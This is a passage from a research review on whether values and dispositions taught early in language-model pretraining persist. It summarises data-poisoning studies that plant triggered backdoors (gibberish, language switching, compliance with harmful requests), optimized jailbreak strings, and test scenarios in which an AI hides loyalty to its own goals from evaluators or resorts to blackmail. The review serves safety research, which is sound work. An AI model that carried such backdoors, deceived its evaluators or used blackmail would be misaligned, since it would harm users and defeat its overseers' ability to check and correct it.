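Apertus also provides the clearest exception to persistence. Its first available checkpoint, at 210 billion tokens, already had usable directions, and most early directions still worked in the finished assistant. But directions for evil from before 13 trillion tokens, about 87 percent of the way through the run, had almost no effect in the finished assistant. Early directions for evil, the trait most relevant to safety, therefore transferred well in only one of the two models.

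### Capabilities hidden beneath fine-tuning

Post-training can change what a model does without removing what it learned before. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied this using small networks whose abilities they knew exactly. They used a program to write abilities directly into the weights of some networks, and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar.

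In one task, Jain and colleagues took a network that could already count how often a certain letter appeared in a string and fine-tuned it to count a different letter. In some of the fine-tuning data, the two counts always differed by the same number, $q$, so the network could get the right answer by counting the old letter and adding $q$. They call this kind of small addition a wrapper. If $f$ is the original ability and $g$ the wrapper, the fine-tuned network computes $g(f(x))$ and still contains $f$.

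They found such wrappers in three ways. Removing a few weights or neurons could make a network perform its old task again. A probe could still recover the old answers from the network's activations. When the network was trained again on some of the original data, the old ability returned within a few steps, much like savings. They also found supporting evidence in language models trained on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories.

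Jain and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying abilities. Their conclusion applies to fine-tuning with a learning rate 10 to 1,000 times lower than the pretraining average, so it doesn't show that abilities survive another trillion tokens of pretraining at close to the peak rate. A model may also lose more in practice. One of Akter and colleagues' models did much worse on a broad knowledge test after post-training, although it's unclear from the scores alone whether the knowledge was lost or hidden.

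The persona results extend the idea to a much larger model, Olmo 3, but the effect of post-training varied by stage. Supervised fine-tuning weakened only the effect of the impolite direction. Preference optimization weakened the effects of the evil and sycophantic directions, and reinforcement learning reduced them only slightly more. The directions still influenced the model after post-training.

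### From a represented trait to a value

A model can have a usable representation of a trait and still almost never act on it. In Moskvoretskii and colleagues' tests, Olmo 3 at the end of pretraining averaged about 2 out of 100 for evil when it wrote about neutral situations without steering. Adding the evil direction taken from character descriptions raised the score by about 13 points.

This representation can be useful to a harmless model. Predicting the next line of a novel may require representing what a villain would do, and refusing a harmful request requires detecting the harm. The same caution applies to a probe that separates safe from harmful text. Tigges and colleagues point out that probes can find information the model doesn't use.

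Steering is better evidence than a probe because it shows that the rest of the network responds to the direction. But it adds a large artificial change to the model's activations, so it shows what the model can do rather than what it tends to do. Removing a direction would be more informative. If a model became less honest in ordinary conversations without its honesty direction, that would be evidence that the direction helps produce its honesty.

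Even a well-developed character may have little influence on the assistant. Minder and colleagues found that teaching a persona in pretraining helped less when the post-training data didn't match the persona.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues argue that developers should intervene on traits during pretraining, especially in its earliest stages. Their results don't establish that this would work, because they studied existing models and didn't change any training data. The trait directions changed most early in the run, so they might be easier to shape then, but the changes might also be easier to undo. An experiment that placed data targeting a trait only early in training could test this. It would have to compare how the finished models behave without steering, because even a model that never saw that data would probably have a direction for the trait.

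## Whether dispositions are forgotten differently from facts and text

Ordinary text probably kept renewing the persona directions in Olmo 3, and it may affect behavior in a similar way. After a model learns a fact about an obscure town, the town may never come up again, whereas politeness or truthfulness is relevant to a large share of later text. That text might make dispositions last longer than facts and passages, or it might replace dispositions sooner.

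### Neutral, supporting and opposing text

The predictions in this table come from reasoning, not from experiments. Later text is neutral if it is unrelated to what the model learned, supporting if it teaches the same thing again, and opposing if it teaches something incompatible.

| Later text | A passage | A fact | A disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Fades within billions of tokens | Fades, usually more slowly | Fades slowly, but little text is truly neutral |
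| Supporting | Lasts only if near-exact copies recur | Lasts if mentions in any wording recur often enough | Lasts, although the later text may be doing all the work |
| Opposing | Rarely happens | A correction replaces it, but most rare facts never meet one | Later examples replace it, quickly if they are common |

A simple formula shows why frequent use can help or harm. Suppose a model shows a behavior with probability $p_0$ after its early lessons. Among later examples where the behavior could appear, a share $q$ show it, and each example moves the model's probability a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the way toward $q$. After $n$ such examples,

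$$p_n = q + (p_0 - q)(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, ten relevant examples leave 99 percent of the original difference between $p_0$ and $q$, and 10,000 leave less than 0.01 percent. A rare fact may come up ten times in the rest of a run, while politeness comes up millions of times. On this account, the more often a disposition comes up, the more its persistence depends on $q$ rather than on early training. Like the toy model of placement, the formula leaves out path dependence.

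A language model learns that different characters behave differently, so training on novels with rude teenagers need not make it predict that a doctor will be rude. A disposition that belongs to a narrow role, such as that of an AI assistant, may come up in few later documents and be forgotten much like a rare fact.

### Planted behaviors and neutral text

Security researchers have made the most direct measurements, because they study whether an attacker could plant a behavior through training data. The behavior usually appears only after a trigger, a phrase that ordinary text doesn't contain, so later training on ordinary text does little to directly encourage or discourage it.

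In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a tendency to produce gibberish in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 documents, scattered at random through pretraining, were enough at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the largest models, the planted documents were about a billion tokens apart, so their effects must have partly survived gaps of that length. This doesn't show that behaviors are forgotten differently from facts, because on the curves that Chang and colleagues fitted, a fact would keep about 45 percent of its gain over a billion tokens.

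In the same study, Souly and colleagues resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from its halfway point and used planted examples to teach it to switch from English to German after a trigger. It soon did so almost every time. They then trained it on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens. The behavior weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the planted examples with ordinary text.

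In another test, they planted the behavior about 1,000 steps before the end of Pythia's run. Its success rate fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of further training, as Chang and colleagues found for invented facts. The learning rate was near its minimum, which probably slowed the decline. So far, the planted behavior seems to fade much as a fact does, though both tests covered only a few billion tokens.

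At first the model also switched language after phrases that merely resembled the trigger, but training on clean text quickly removed this side effect. The clean text may have counteracted switching after similar phrases without affecting switching after the trigger itself.

Unrelated training can also weaken a broader disposition. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) compared two versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. One learned its intended behavior only in supervised fine-tuning, while the other was first midtrained on a specification of that behavior. During later fine-tuning on unrelated, benign data, the first lost as much as 88 percent of its improvement over the base model, and the second lost 39 percent. Broader teaching may have made the behavior more durable, but the second model also had an extra stage of relevant training. The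 paper describes its results as suggestive.

### When later text opposes a behavior

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) planted four behaviors in separate models by placing text at random positions throughout a 100-billion-token pretraining run. The planted text made up 0.1 percent of the run. They then trained the models as assistants using supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization, including examples of safe answers.

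Producing gibberish, repeating the prompt, and favoring particular products or false claims in comparisons were all still measurable afterwards, but the fourth behavior, complying with harmful requests, was not. This fits the predictions above, because the safety examples directly opposed only the fourth behavior. But these models may have been too weak to give coherent harmful answers. They often produced broken text after the trigger, so the planted data still had some effect even though the intended behavior didn't appear.

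The preference for products and false claims needed no trigger, which makes it the closest of the four to a disposition. But it concerned specific pairs, such as two brands of printer, so it resembles a collection of facts more than a general tendency.

Training on examples that directly contradict a behavior can remove it much faster than training on neutral text. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their language-switching Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, and the planted behavior had almost disappeared after 250 steps.

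*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) shows the same effect in simple learners that are not language models. A small network learned conduct from simulated humans and violated it with a probability below 0.001. The environment then began to reward only task completion. Without replay, the network violated the conduct every time by the end of this phase, but with full replay of its earlier experience, its violation probability stayed at or below 0.0001.

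When the order was reversed, early experience had a lasting effect on the network with full replay. After 2,000 generations of task-only reward and 20,000 of learning from humans, it still violated the expected conduct about 10 percent of the time. The early phase made up 9 percent of its experience, so the network seems to have given all its data equal weight. Ordinary pretraining is closer to the version without replay.

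### A rule that loses to a more common pattern

A model can lose a learned behavior to opposing text even if the data never changes. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, trained a model with 11.5 million parameters on web text and tested whether it followed the rule of predicting "she" after a girl's name, as in "Sue cried because she". Accuracy reached 94 percent by step 925 of 4,400 but was near zero by step 3,500, although text supporting the rule kept appearing. The model still chose "he" after boys' names. Web text uses "he" more often overall, and this pattern had overridden the rule. The change did not show in the loss curve. In children's stories, where text supporting the rule is far more common, the rule survived in all nine runs.

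Li and Sreedhar tested the effect of such competition more directly with the rule that "an" comes before a vowel. They changed a share of the correct uses of "an" in the children's stories to "a", then trained models from scratch on each version.

| Share of "an" changed to "a" | Share of cases still supporting the rule | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96% | 96% |
| 50% | 48% | 67% |
| 67% | 32% | 49% |
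| 75% | 24% | 29% |
| 90% | 10% | 13% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

Accuracy fell along with support, consistent with the formula for $p_n$, although accuracy measures only which word the model ranks first, not the probability it assigns to that word. The edits applied to the whole run, so the experiment shows the effect of the overall balance of evidence, not of its timing.

Larger models may be better at keeping a rule that conflicts with a more common pattern. All the public Pythia and OLMo models that Li and Sreedhar tested learned the pronoun rule early. The smallest Pythia models then lost it, but this collapse did not occur in those with 410 million parameters or more.

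### Lessons that stop early

A limited search found no experiment that included data about values or conduct only in the first part of pretraining and then continued training for a long time without it. The closest experiments are a fine-tuning experiment and another test of the pronoun rule.

In the fine-tuning experiment, Souly and colleagues taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama assistant to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. When they spread the planted examples throughout fine-tuning, success depended mainly on the number of planted examples, even when the dataset grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. When they put the planted examples only at the beginning, the behavior fell almost to zero after 100,000 clean examples, however many planted ones the model had seen. The clean examples were harmless instructions, so none of them directly trained the model against the behavior.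 But the model had already finished pretraining, so the experiment can't show whether a network early in pretraining would have built on what it learned from the planted examples.

In some runs, a small number of planted examples had a lasting effect when they came at the beginning of fine-tuning, but none when they came at the end, after the model had trained on benign data. This suggests path dependence. Souly and colleagues suspect that the benign training made the behavior harder to learn, but they have no good explanation for this.

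Li and Sreedhar added text supporting the pronoun rule only to the first 2,400 steps of the web run. By the end of the run, the three models' accuracies were 17, 36 and 66 percent, and none had recovered the rule. Only one model had followed the rule while the extra text continued. It reached 100 percent, then fell to 66 after the text stopped. The experiment therefore provides one clear case of a model losing a rule taught only early in training, and the later web text opposed that rule.

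Adding the text only after step 2,800 also failed in all three models, so timing wasn't the only problem. Spreading it through the whole run failed in all three too, even at three times the density that sustained the rule in children's stories. The added sentences used different names from those in the test, so the models may have learned about those names without learning a general rule about girls' names. Stories about invented AI characters could fail in a similar way if a model learns how those characters behave but doesn't apply it to other AI systems.

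### Social bias from checkpoint to checkpoint

Models pick up social biases from ordinary text, so these biases show how dispositions develop without being deliberately trained in. Early studies found that they develop unevenly. In *The Birth of Bias*, van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022) tracked a small language model of an older type as it trained on Wikipedia and found that its representation of gender went through distinct phases. *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022) reports that gender bias fluctuated in two other early models, BERT and RoBERTa. Bias measured at one early checkpoint may therefore be a poor predictor of bias in the finished model.

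Opposing text can weaken a bias even late in the run, as it did when Biderman and colleagues changed the pronouns in the last part of Pythia's training data.

Most evidence on political lean comes from finished models. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) placed models in all four quadrants of a political compass and suggested that a shift from older books to web text could partly explain the differences. But the models also differed in design, and comparing them only at the end of training can't show whether early or late text had more influence.

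Recent studies of Olmo 3 track bias only from the end of pretraining onward. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of bias in the 7-billion-parameter model. The proportion of deep bias rose only from 9.8 percent after pretraining to 12.6 percent after post-training, while shallow bias rose from 8.0 to 38.9 percent. Some individual deep biases could still have faded as others appeared, keeping the proportion fairly stable. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that the distribution of neurons linked to social bias changed very little across eight post-training checkpoints, and inferred that pretraining had largely determined it. The study tested no pretraining checkpoints, which it describes as unavailable, although other researchers have used Olmo 3's.

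Some dispositions form late in training, so there is no early version to preserve. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) traced a preference for harmless options in the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 assistant. The preference stayed at the base model's level through supervised fine-tuning, then jumped during preference optimization. A reasoning version of Olmo 3 went through the same kinds of training but never acquired the preference, probably because its preference data ranked responses by the quality of their reasoning instead of by how an assistant should behave.

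### Learned first, forgotten last

The examples a neural network learns first are often the last it forgets. In the experiments behind this finding, all the examples were available from the start, and the network learned some faster than others. The experiments therefore did not test whether teaching values early makes a network retain them longer.

Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2024), in *Forgetting Order of Continual Learning*, trained ten image classifiers on half the categories in a dataset and then on the other half. They defined an example's learning speed as the share of passes through the first half after which the network classified it correctly. Examples learned faster were much more likely to be remembered after training on the second half. The correlation was 0.995, but it was calculated from averages over groups of examples, which removes most of the variation between individual examples.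 Even when some old images were replayed, the networks forgot the slowly learned examples first.

The pattern is weaker in language models. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024), in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 21 multiple-choice tasks, tried to make it forget each task by training it on random answers, and then retrained it on the correct ones. The examples it relearned first tended to be the ones it had forgotten last, but the correlation was modest. The comparison also uses the order of relearning, not the order in which the model first learned the skill during pretraining.

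The differences that Zhang, Choshen and Andreas found between tasks are more informative about dispositions. Training on random answers easily disrupted the model's ability to judge whether one sentence follows from another. But the model often still answered new questions about science or everyday physics correctly, even after it had learned to give random answers to the training questions. Skills were harder to remove if the model had been confident in its answers and if the questions produced more varied internal activity, which they treat as a sign of a broader task. Task difficulty made no consistent difference. Even when the model seemed to have forgotten a task, probes could still recover correct answers from its activations.

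If dispositions behave like these skills, a broad and firmly established one should be harder to remove than a narrow or tentative one. That would be a reason to teach a value in many different contexts, but not a particular reason to teach it in the first tenth of the run.

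## Moving safety data and stories about AI within the run

Two research groups have each pretrained a language model several times to find out when to introduce safety material. The material covers thousands of situations, so the results are more direct evidence about dispositions than those from experiments that plant a single behavior. Both studies kept using the material until the end of pretraining or later, so they can measure only what early exposure adds when later exposure follows.

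### Rewritten web pages and a marker for harm

Sam and colleagues took their safety data from *Safety Pretraining*, an earlier project that several of them had worked on. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) argued there that unsafe patterns are hard to remove once a model has learned them in pretraining, so they changed the pretraining text. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to rewrite harmful web pages, keeping the factual content but adding an explanation of why acting on it would be dangerous. The most harmful pages became short conversations in which someone makes a harmful request and the assistant declines, gives a reason and sometimes suggests something safer.

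They also inserted a marker meaning "potentially unsafe content" into harmful documents, with a 5 percent chance at each position. The model learns to predict this marker like any other token, so its estimate that the marker comes next serves as a warning that the text is turning harmful.

SafeBeam, a text generation method, uses this warning. The model writes ten continuations in parallel, and the software discards the half in which the marker is most likely to come next. Ordinary sampling doesn't use the warning and picks each token at random from the ten most likely, in proportion to their probabilities.

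Maini and colleagues measured attack success, the share of harmful requests a model goes along with, after fine-tuning on mathematics problems. They report that their approach cut it from 38.8 to about 8 percent. With the same pretraining data but ordinary sampling instead of SafeBeam, it fell only to 23.0 percent. SafeBeam therefore accounted for about half of the improvement, though it can work only because the model learned the marker in pretraining.

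### Three starting points

In that project, the safety data was present from the first step. Sam and colleagues repeated this with a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 600 billion tokens of educational web pages, mathematics, code and synthetic text. They then trained other models first on text that had passed a safety filter, adding the safety data later, and trained one model only on filtered text.

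| Start of safety data | Filtered text beforehand | Text including safety data | Relative dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of the run | 0 | 600B tokens | 100% |
| 20% | 120B | 480B | 80% |
| 60% | 360B | 240B | 40% |
| Never | 600B | 0 | 0% |

The last column assumes that safety data made up a constant share of the text once it began. A later start changes the amount of safety data the model sees. It also delays when the model learns about dangerous topics and how to treat them, because the rewritten and tagged documents cover topics that the filter had kept out.

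The researchers tested each model at three points. They gave the base model the opening of a harmful text and checked whether it continued. After instruction tuning, which included some examples of refusals, they tested it on four standard collections of harmful requests. They tested it again after fine-tuning it for one pass through GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because even harmless fine-tuning can erode an assistant's refusals. In a separate test, software searched for a string of characters that would make each model begin its answer to a harmful request with "Sure".

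| What they tested | Safest start with ordinary sampling | Safest start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | About 20%, but the paper is inconsistent | 0% |
| With an optimized attack string | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

The attack success rates appear only as plots. For base models, the axis runs to 35 percent, and the model without safety data was the least safe under ordinary sampling. After instruction tuning, the axis ends at 6 percent, so the rates for different starting points can't have differed by more than a few percentage points. After the mathematics training, the axis runs to 60 percent, and the researchers see the clearest effect of timing at this stage. An evaluation that stopped after instruction tuning would have made the starting point look almost irrelevant.

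The paper is inconsistent about which starting point for safety data worked best after the mathematics training with ordinary sampling. The revised abstract puts it at 20 to 60 percent of the run, the results discussion at roughly 20 percent, and the caption of the relevant plot at 0 or 20 percent. Only a start at 20 percent fits all three. The paper also uses "early" inconsistently, in one passage applying it to a start at 60 percent. Citing the study as evidence for safety training from the first token means relying on its SafeBeam results.

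### What the first fifth of the run contributed

The models whose safety data starts at 0 and 20 percent of the run differ only in the first 120 billion tokens, so this is one of the few comparisons that isolate the beginning of a run. With ordinary sampling, safety data in that first fifth brought no clear benefit and may have done slight harm. The model with the later start did as well or better, which can't easily be explained by its having seen less safety data, since that should make a model less safe.

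With SafeBeam, including the tagged text in the first fifth of the run did help against ordinary harmful requests. The model that saw this text from the start had a quarter more practice at predicting the marker than the model that started at 20 percent, and that extra practice alone could explain its advantage. If so, a developer could get the same result by starting later and using more tagged text.

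One explanation for both findings is that tagged documents teach a model what harmful text looks like and how to write it, as well as when the marker is likely. Training on more of them may then make the model write harmful text more readily when nothing filters its output, but also give SafeBeam a more accurate warning. Sam and colleagues suggest instead that safety lessons last better if the model first trains on a good amount of general text. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations. Even if the first is right, the tagged text can't be purely harmful, because the model that never saw any was the least safe.

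The results with optimized attack strings are harder to explain. SafeBeam protected models much better when safety data started 20 or 60 percent of the way through the run than when it started at the beginning. The researchers call this surprising, since the pattern was reversed for ordinary requests.

The smaller differences may well be due to chance. Each pretraining run took six to seven days on 32 H100 processors, and the study describes one run per starting point. The error bands for ordinary sampling come from generating the answers five times, so they don't show how much two models trained on the same data would differ. SafeBeam has no error bands because it always gives the same output.

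### Probes, refusals and general ability

Sam and colleagues trained their probes on 500 safe and 500 harmful web documents labelled by GPT-4o-mini. They measured separation as the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful document above a random safe one, where 0.5 is chance. Separation was highest in models that had the marker from the start. Without the marker, an earlier start helped only slightly.

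This is weaker evidence for early teaching than it may seem, because training a model to predict the marker also trains it to tell safe text from harmful text. The differences are also small. In the middle layer of the base models, the scores all lie between roughly 0.66 and 0.71, and the final layer separates the documents only somewhat better. Even the best of these probes would misclassify many documents.

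Starting safety data early did not seem to damage general ability. The average score on seven tests of science, common sense, trivia and mathematics was 37.2 percent when the data started at 0 percent of the run, 36.7 when it started at 20 percent, 35.6 when it started at 60 percent, and 36.1 without safety data. The scores span 1.6 points and don't consistently rise or fall with the amount of safety data, so most of the variation may be noise.

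The researchers also gave the models harmless requests to check whether they had become too cautious. With ordinary sampling, models with an earlier start complied slightly more often. With SafeBeam, these models refused slightly more often, but the answers they gave were more helpful.

### Stories in which an AI behaves well

Tice and colleagues studied documents that describe other AI systems in difficult situations, rather than telling the model to refuse. Their theory is that a model asked to play an AI assistant will draw on whatever it has read about how AIs behave.

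In one test scenario, the model has to design its own successor. It can make the successor follow the developers' written goals, or make it loyal to the model's own goals and hide this from evaluators. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 such questions from articles, podcasts and similar material about AI safety, and 1,503 from textbook chapters.

For each question based on an article, other language models then wrote thousands of documents in which an AI faces a similar choice. The documents average about 740 tokens and take the form of research papers, news reports, lectures, science fiction and film plots. In one version, the AI takes the aligned action and the text explains why it avoided the alternative. In the other, it takes the misaligned action. The researchers created no documents for the textbook questions, to test whether the lessons carried over to new situations.

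They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining that included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions. In the models with stories throughout, the stories made up about 1 percent of both stages. Another model had no added stories but trained on text from which a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI, about 9 percent of the documents. These are the rates at which the base models chose the misaligned action when prompted as an AI assistant:

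| Training data | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary web text plus misaligned stories | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary web text plus aligned stories | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 45 to 9 percent is large, but the stories written for the experiment included about 2,800 matching documents for each of those questions, so the model could have learned the answers almost one by one. The textbook questions are therefore the better test, and the fall from 40 to 6 percent on them suggests that the model learned something more general about how an AI assistant chooses.

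The model also learned this while the web text still contained its usual stories about dangerous AI. Adding positive stories helped more than removing negative ones, so a developer may not need to clean the whole corpus. The result fits the idea that a model's disposition comes to reflect the balance of evidence in its training data. But choosing between two written options is very different from acting in the world, and Tice and colleagues describe their results as measures of what a model tends to choose, not of what it could carry out.

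### The same kind of stories, much later

To test timing, they took the model pretrained on ordinary web text and added stories only during midtraining, the last 9 percent of base-model training. In another version, they added the stories after midtraining by training on another billion tokens, half of them stories and half replayed midtraining text. Both versions used half a billion tokens of stories, compared with 5.5 billion for the model that had them throughout.

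In the base models, both aligned and misaligned stories had a larger effect when inserted later. For the short continuation, much of this is probably because stories made up half the tokens and the test followed immediately.

The model with stories only in midtraining is more informative. It had the same midtraining mixture as the model with stories throughout, whose preceding 500 billion tokens also included 5 billion tokens of stories. If early training lays a foundation for later training, those extra stories should have strengthened the effect of the later ones, but the measured effect was smaller with them. Saturation could explain why the extra stories added nothing, but not why they would reduce the effect. The reduction may be due to chance, since each condition had only one run.

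Post-training changed the order slightly. It consisted of supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, including 150,000 about safety, followed by preference optimization on 270,000 pairs of answers. Afterwards, on the questions from articles, the model with aligned stories throughout chose the misaligned action in 13.2 percent of cases, compared with 15.2 percent for the model with stories only in the short continuation.

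If the difference of 2 points is real, it suggests that the effect of stories spread through pretraining holds up a little better under post-training. But that model was trained on eleven times as many story tokens, so the study can't show whether the extra tokens or their timing helped. The published error bars cover only variation across eight ways of wording and ordering each question. Tice and colleagues conclude that such stories may not need to be included from the start, and their results support this.

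The most quoted post-training result comes from a more favorable test, in which the models also received a system prompt telling them to be helpful, harmless and honest. With that prompt, the model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action in 34 percent of cases, and the model with aligned stories throughout did so in 9 percent. The 13.2 percent for the latter model apparently comes from the test without the prompt. That is higher than the 9 percent it scored before post-training, so this model became slightly less aligned during post-training.

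The researchers attribute the increase to a mismatch in content. Their stories were about AI systems that deceive and seek power, while the safety examples in post-training were mostly about users asking for toxic or dangerous material. If so, post-training did little to reinforce what the model had learned from the stories.

### Misaligned stories and what they left behind

Oddly, the model trained on stories about misaligned AI throughout training was less aligned as a base model than the one trained on ordinary web text, but more aligned after post-training. It even seemed to become more aligned during midtraining, while it was still being trained on these stories. When the stories were added only late in training, some of the harm to alignment lasted through post-training.

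Tice and colleagues suggest that the improvement may occur because a model that has read a great deal about bad behavior represents it more clearly, which gives post-training a better target to suppress. Sam and colleagues' finding that filtered text alone produced the least safe base model is broadly consistent with this. In both cases, models seem to have kept their knowledge of harm while the tendency to cause it disappeared or at least became easier to train away.

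This is a problem for the simplest argument for teaching values early, which is that early lessons are hard to overwrite. If they were, misaligned stories from the start of training should have done more lasting damage than misaligned stories at the end. Instead, the stories at the end did more, even though the model trained on such stories throughout had seen far more of them. This is one experiment with one kind of post-training, and a different mixture of safety data might have left more of the early damage in place.

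Training on stories also reduced general ability. After post-training, the average over seven tests was 49 percent for the model trained on ordinary web text, 47 percent for both late versions and 45 percent for the version with aligned stories throughout. On easy science questions, the version with stories throughout scored 74 percent, compared with 85 percent for the ordinary model and 83 percent for both late versions. Part of the gap may come from the new data order in that run.

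In other tests, the effect of the aligned stories lasted through further harmless training, but the stories did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of unsafe examples begins to behave badly in many other situations. The experiment included no reinforcement learning, so whether the effect would survive the heavier post-training of commercial models remained untested. OpenAI has since followed up on the work.

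### Principles in midtraining and preferences in pretraining

Late insertion is attractive in practice because a developer can add lessons to an existing base model and try again if they don't work. Researchers from Oxford and Geodesic Research, the group behind the stories about AI, have since tested it with more explicit lessons. According to the University of Oxford's *New research investigates whether introducing constitutional principles earlier can improve AI safety* (2026), they built a midtraining dataset from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to think and behave.

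The researchers compared the resulting models with a control model after midtraining, after supervised fine-tuning and after further training on unrelated tasks. The models with constitutional midtraining stayed more aligned on several evaluations, including questions unlike those in their training data, and were less likely to use blackmail in test scenarios. Some of these advantages faded more when the models were under pressure or faced conflicting values. Including the constitutional material mattered more than how the researchers organized it.

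"Earlier" in the summary's title means before post-training. Relative to pretraining, the experiment tests late placement, and it supports the view that lessons can last through some later training without starting at the first token. It can't show whether the same material would have worked better or worse in pretraining. A separate project, synthetic persona pretraining, compares lessons given throughout pretraining with lessons given late.

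Before any of these studies, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) used human preferences in the pretraining of models with roughly 100 million parameters. According to Sam and colleagues, these models produced less toxic text than models fine-tuned for that purpose. The result is an early sign that waiting until after pretraining can be too late, though it doesn't isolate the effect of the start of pretraining.

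| Study | Start of the lessons | End of the lessons | Dose | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam and colleagues | 0, 20 or 60% of pretraining, or never | End of pretraining | Smaller with a later start | Compliance with harmful requests |
| Tice and colleagues, throughout | First tokens | End of midtraining | 5.5B tokens | Misaligned choices in scenarios |
| Tice and colleagues, midtraining | After 500B tokens | End of midtraining | 0.5B tokens | Same |
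| Tice and colleagues, continuation | After 550B tokens | 1B tokens later | 0.5B tokens | Same |
| Oxford and Geodesic | Midtraining, or never | Midtraining | One dataset based on a constitution | Safety questions and blackmail scenarios |
| Korbak and colleagues | Pretraining, or only fine-tuning | Same stage | Differs by stage | Toxicity |

Equalizing the dose would be fairly simple. In Sam and colleagues' design, a model that starts getting safety data 20 percent of the way through the run would need a share of it 1.25 times as large, and one that starts at 60 percent would need a share 2.5 times as large. All 5.5 billion tokens of stories about AI would fit into midtraining if they made up 11 percent of it. A model that saw that many stories only in midtraining might do better than the one that saw them throughout, or it might overfit to them.

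Changing when the safety data ends would take one more pretraining run. Sam and colleagues could train a model with safety data for the first 120 billion tokens and on filtered text for the remaining 480 billion, then compare it with their existing model that never saw safety data. At their scale, this would take about 5,000 H100 hours, a quarter of what each of the larger models in the study of AI stories required.

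## Training on a written set of values from the first token

In the studies of safety data and AI stories, the models that started earlier were also trained on more of the material. Minder and colleagues avoided this problem in their work on synthetic persona pretraining by training two models on the same material, one throughout pretraining and the other only at the end. The first model did much better on tests of values.

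### How the lessons get into the text

The values come from a constitution of 35 short articles in six domains, such as honesty, wellbeing, and harm and safety. The researchers wrote it with the help of AI agents and modeled it on Anthropic's constitution for Claude. One article permits influencing people through evidence and argument, but not through emotional manipulation.

An automatic classifier scored the harmfulness of documents in a 500-billion-token sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data from 0 to 5. The researchers selected every document that scored 3 or more, plus a random set of lower-scoring documents with the same total number of tokens, so that the model wouldn't see moral reasoning only next to harmful text. Together these made up 51.4 million documents, about 10 percent of the total. The classifier had scored many ordinary pages as harmful. Claude Opus 4.6 rechecked 975 documents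 with the top score and rated 61 percent of them benign.

In each selected document, the researchers picked a random point and had a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model write a comment, which they call a reflection, on the text up to there. The model writes in the first person, discusses the ethical stakes and cites articles of the constitution by number. For harmless text, one short sentence is enough. Reflections average 53 tokens and total 2.7 billion tokens, or 0.55 percent of the training text.

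A special marker precedes each reflection, and the same marker later opens the assistant's turn in conversations. The model trains on predicting the document and the reflection but not the marker, so it learns what kind of text follows the marker without learning to insert it. The researchers also hide the reflection from the model when it predicts the rest of the document.

### Five models from three pretraining runs

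The researchers compared five versions of each model. The final stage in this table is the last 10 percent of an ordinary run, when the learning rate falls to zero.

| Model | Reflections before the final stage | Reflections in the final stage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | None |
| Filtered (no training on harmful documents) | None | None |
| First-token | In about 10% of documents | In about 10% of documents |
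| Midtraining | None | All of them |
| Both | In about 10% of documents | All of them again |

The midtraining model starts from the ordinary model's checkpoint just before the final stage and goes through all the selected documents again, now with their reflections. Since it has already trained on the documents, the researchers count only the loss on the reflections and use the documents as context. They state that the first-token and midtraining models therefore have exactly the same set of tokens counted in their loss.

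An appendix casts some doubt on this. It describes the new stage as replacing the original one, with loss only on the reflections, which would leave out the last tenth of the ordinary text. But the length of the stage suggests that the text is still included. At 3 billion parameters, the stage has about 70 million sequences, and the selected documents fill 51 million of them. The remaining 19 million are close to the roughly 20 million that the original stage's ordinary text would fill.

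The two models train on the same number of tokens but differ in other ways. The midtraining model's last stage takes 72,895 steps instead of about 25,000, because each selected document occupies a whole sequence, which is on average nearly half padding. The first-token model learns a document and its reflection in the same update, while the midtraining model usually learned the document long before its reflection.

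Some of the midtraining model's disadvantage may come from learning the documents and their reflections separately, rather than from learning the reflections late. In a small version of the first-token model, the researchers removed the loss on harmful documents but kept it on the reflections, and the score on constitution questions fell to about the ordinary model's level. The comparison is inexact because this small model never learned to predict the harmful documents. Holding the selected documents back until midtraining, then training on them together with their reflections, would test this explanation.

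At each size, the five models come from only three pretraining runs, because the two midtraining variants branch off existing runs after 90 percent of the steps. So when the midtraining model behaves like the ordinary one, or the model with both placements behaves like the first-token one, the similarity isn't independent confirmation.

The first-token model is trained on reflections until the end of the run, so it doesn't test whether what a model learns early persists. The model card for dlab-spp's *t0-3b-base* describes reflections "throughout the entire pretraining run", and the model's last two checkpoints fall in the period when the learning rate declines. Selected documents fill about a fifth of the sequences, so a typical batch, including the last one before post-training, has nearly 190 reflections.

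### Values

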